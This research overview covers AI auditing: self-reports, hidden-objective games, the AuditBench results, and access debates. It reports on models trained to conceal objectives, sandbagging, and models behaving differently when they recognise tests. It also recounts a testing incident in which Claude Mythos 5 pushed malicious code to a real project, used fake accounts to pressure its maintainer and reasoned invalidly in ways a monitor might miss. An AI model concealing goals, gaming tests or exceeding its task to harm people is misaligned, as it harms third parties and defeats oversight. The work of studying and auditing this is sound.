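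There is a reasonable case for treating these reports as weak evidence. Steering changes them in the expected direction, and the injection experiments show that models can sometimes report internal changes that the text doesn't reveal. Psychologists find human self-reports useful even though those also depend on wording, and asking about an emotion can change it. If a model did suffer, its reports might be among the few signs available, and ignoring them could be a serious mistake.

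Training might also make the reports better. Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that developers train models on questions about themselves with checkable answers, in the hope that accuracy would carry over to questions that nobody can check. Geiping's models show that training on checkable questions can work for some internal facts. There is less evidence that the accuracy carries over. Binder's trained models did not improve consistently on other tests of self-knowledge, except on a task that closely resembled their training.

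One reason to discount a model's reports about its own states is that models learn to talk about feelings from people, and developers then train them further in how to talk about themselves. Lindsey found that this later training strongly affected how models responded to introspective questions. Martorell and Bianchi cite a finding that models' answers to a welfare questionnaire changed when researchers reworded it without altering its meaning. A model that gives itself and the user similar ratings may be describing the mood of the conversation rather than its own state.

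One way to compare the two positions is to ask how much a report should change someone's estimate. A low happiness rating multiplies the odds that a model is in distress by

*P*(low rating | distress) / *P*(low rating | no distress)

If distressed models gave low ratings 30% of the time and other models did so 25% of the time, a low rating would raise the odds of distress by a factor of 1.2, which is weak evidence but not worthless. But nobody has a set of models known to be in distress, so nobody can measure either percentage. People who discount the reports can argue that the ratio might be 1, or below 1 if training taught models to sound content.

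On present evidence, a single rating from an API deserves very little weight as a measure of the model's state during the conversation. A large change in ratings between versions of a model would be worth investigating, but it could also come from new training in how the model talks about itself. A developer can read probes before asking the question and check whether the rating tracks them. Even a close match would not show whether the model feels anything, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results.

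## Finding a hidden objective from behaviour

A model that has learned an objective its developer didn't intend may also have learned not to reveal it when asked. In that case, an auditor with only API access has to infer the objective from the model's other behaviour. Researchers test how well this works by giving a model a hidden objective and asking people who don't know it to find it.

### The auditing game

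*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes such a test. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives extra points to poems that mention the sea. One language model might mention the sea because it picked up the habit from its training text, and another because it aims for whatever the reward model scores highly. Their poems could be identical. The two models would behave differently only if both learned that the reward model also favoured something else, such as long email greetings, because the second would then start writing them.

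Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only API access.

The task was hard through an API partly because the model did not reveal its objective when asked, and partly because its odd behaviours would look unrelated to anyone who had not already thought of reward models. But the API team's failure is weak evidence about API access in general. All four teams studied the same model, and if access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The winning teams also had the training data, which can describe an objective in plain words, so the result doesn't separate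 the value of the weights from the value of the data.

Two of the techniques in that study need no activations: having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and having it continue raw text with no chat formatting. Either may bring out things the model learned to hide only when answering as an assistant. But most chat APIs add the formatting themselves, so their ordinary customers can't use these techniques, even though they count as black-box.

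In a later game, the task was to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box, API-style access was again not enough.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Games between human teams are hard to repeat because nobody can play again after learning the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

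To plant each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. The first used only good, unrevealing answers. The second, KTO, also penalized confessions and produced models that confessed less often.

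The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the planted behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess matched. It did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Needs activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
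| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Black-box tools clearly outperformed the internal tools. The five internal tools worked best on models trained on documents and without KTO, but even there they raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9%, while raw text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models trained with KTO, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than no tool.

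The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. The helper was another language model that wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them on the target and returned the results, whereas most of the internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. Without the helper, the winning techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so their advantage came largely from the variety of the prompts. An auditor with access to the weights could use the same helper and also read the activations.

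Extra information can also make an agent worse. Models steered toward honesty often falsely confessed to misbehavior, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the information was good but the agent couldn't use it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool for examining the model's internals found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

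How well each tool worked varied a great deal by behavior. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On a version trained on documents, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight using an internal tool called a sparse autoencoder, 14 using another internal tool, and 15 using each of two black-box tools. For the models that favored Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because it repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

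The hardest targets were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a commercial model with an unwanted objective would be more like these or the easy ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a deliberately planted behavior may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually over a whole training run.

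AuditBench is also easier than a real audit in one respect. The investigator needs only one correct guess out of ten, and the researchers know which one is correct, whereas a real auditor would have to work out which of ten hypotheses to believe. The investigator has to find a pattern of behavior, such as flattery. The aim behind the pattern, which was the target in the 2025 game, is harder to establish from outside.

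### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for prompts that cause bad behavior, which is much more efficient than guessing. They can look for the internal causes of a failure, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability is easy to bring back. Casper and colleagues also call for access to information outside the model, including its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

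*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit requires, and argues that auditors can do a lot with it. Querying a model repeatedly is easy, works for any design, and carries fewer risks for the developer than handing over the weights. It also measures how the system actually behaves. For example, a regulator could test whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to people with foreign names by sending thousands of requests that differ only in the name and comparing the responses, and access to the weights would add little to the answer.

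These positions conflict less than the titles suggest, because they apply to different questions. Auditors need samples to measure average conduct on a known kind of request, but samples alone can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden conduct, because they can miss it and some backdoors can't be found with any feasible number of queries.

The results of a black-box audit are sure to match how a system would behave in practice only if the model treats the audit like ordinary use, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in calling them "guaranteed to be faithful". There is evidence that recent models often treat audits differently. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript from Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal readings linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from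 32% for Claude Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the recognition changed the model's behavior. Without that information, readers know that the audit was partly unrepresentative but not in which direction.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

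Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

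The model had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

Anthropic had already found four similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic says the prompt in those incidents told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A model that called its targets simulated was therefore repeating its prompt. AISI's case is harder to explain this way, so AISI tested the explanation directly.

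### Replaying the decision

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was a fictional character. If that was the reason, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers summarised the original run up to the point where the model was about to submit its code. They then added statements to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They had the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection made up realistic responses to its commands. Separately,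 they gave the model each edited summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

It took about four additions, on average, before the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample the researchers observed.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is still far below 100%. So the explicit prohibition greatly changed the model's behaviour, while facts about the maintainer had no visible effect.

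Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

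An outsider could do much of this with an API. The method needs the original transcript, the ability to edit what the model reads, and a record of its actions and answers. AISI also had the full text of the models' reasoning and access to the models with safeguards switched off, neither of which an ordinary customer can get.

### Did it know?

The replays are compatible with Mythos 5 having knowingly harmed a real person, but they don't establish it. The answer and the attack came from separate runs, and a question about the maintainer directs the model to evidence that it might never consider while working on the task. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack.

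What the model says about the maintainer can also change during a run. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, as the task went on, Mythos 5 more often said the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The model may not have had one stable belief. As with other self-reports, its answer to a direct question doesn't directly reveal the state that guided its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues favor an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that let it finish the task acceptably. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of such clearly invalid arguments. When asked whether the maintainer was real,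 Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

That pattern suggests a motive, but a strong expectation could also produce it. Most people and machines in a hacking exercise are staged, and a model trained on many such exercises might take any ambiguous detail as a sign of staging, whether or not this helped it finish. To separate the two explanations, one could give the model the same evidence in an exercise that it could complete without touching the maintainer's project. A motive would be the better explanation if the bad arguments disappeared, and an expectation if they remained. Neither explains why the model kept attacking in situations where it would have called the maintainer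 real if asked.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect, partly because they don't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model. They think the motive, if there is one, is probably to complete assigned tasks, but they say this is hard to analyze.

Whatever its cause, this kind of reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on reading it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in the company's earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

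### The same conduct for different reasons

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behavior was. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they looked in its reasoning for an explanation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
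| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, so someone who saw only their actions might call them equally safe. But if their reasoning is a fair guide, GPT-5.5 might well attack when the obstacles are smaller. The categories are rough, though, and many transcripts contain a mixture of reasons.

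Low scores are also hard to interpret because a model may have recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its transcripts. The newer Claude models, which attacked much less, mentioned this far more often. They may have become better behaved, or just better at recognizing this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Someone with access to the weights could try to suppress the recognition by steering the model and see whether the attacks came back.

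GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may instead overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of its transcripts it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. But Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real, so the researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence even when a model states that nothing is real.

### Assessors inside the companies

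Several organizations now argue that outside testers need to work within AI companies. One is Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers don't share. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the finished model can't reveal.

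For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can now require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other outside evaluators get less access.

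OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The company named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with training data and earlier versions of models |
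| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its training and monitoring |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Monitoring and debugging of training | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, with unedited reasoning text and at least one internal-only model |

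This is much more than an API returns. Training data and earlier versions of a model are the kind of evidence the API team lacked in the 2025 game. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program but says it falls short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

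Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to the narrow scopes and the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

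The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It has promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.
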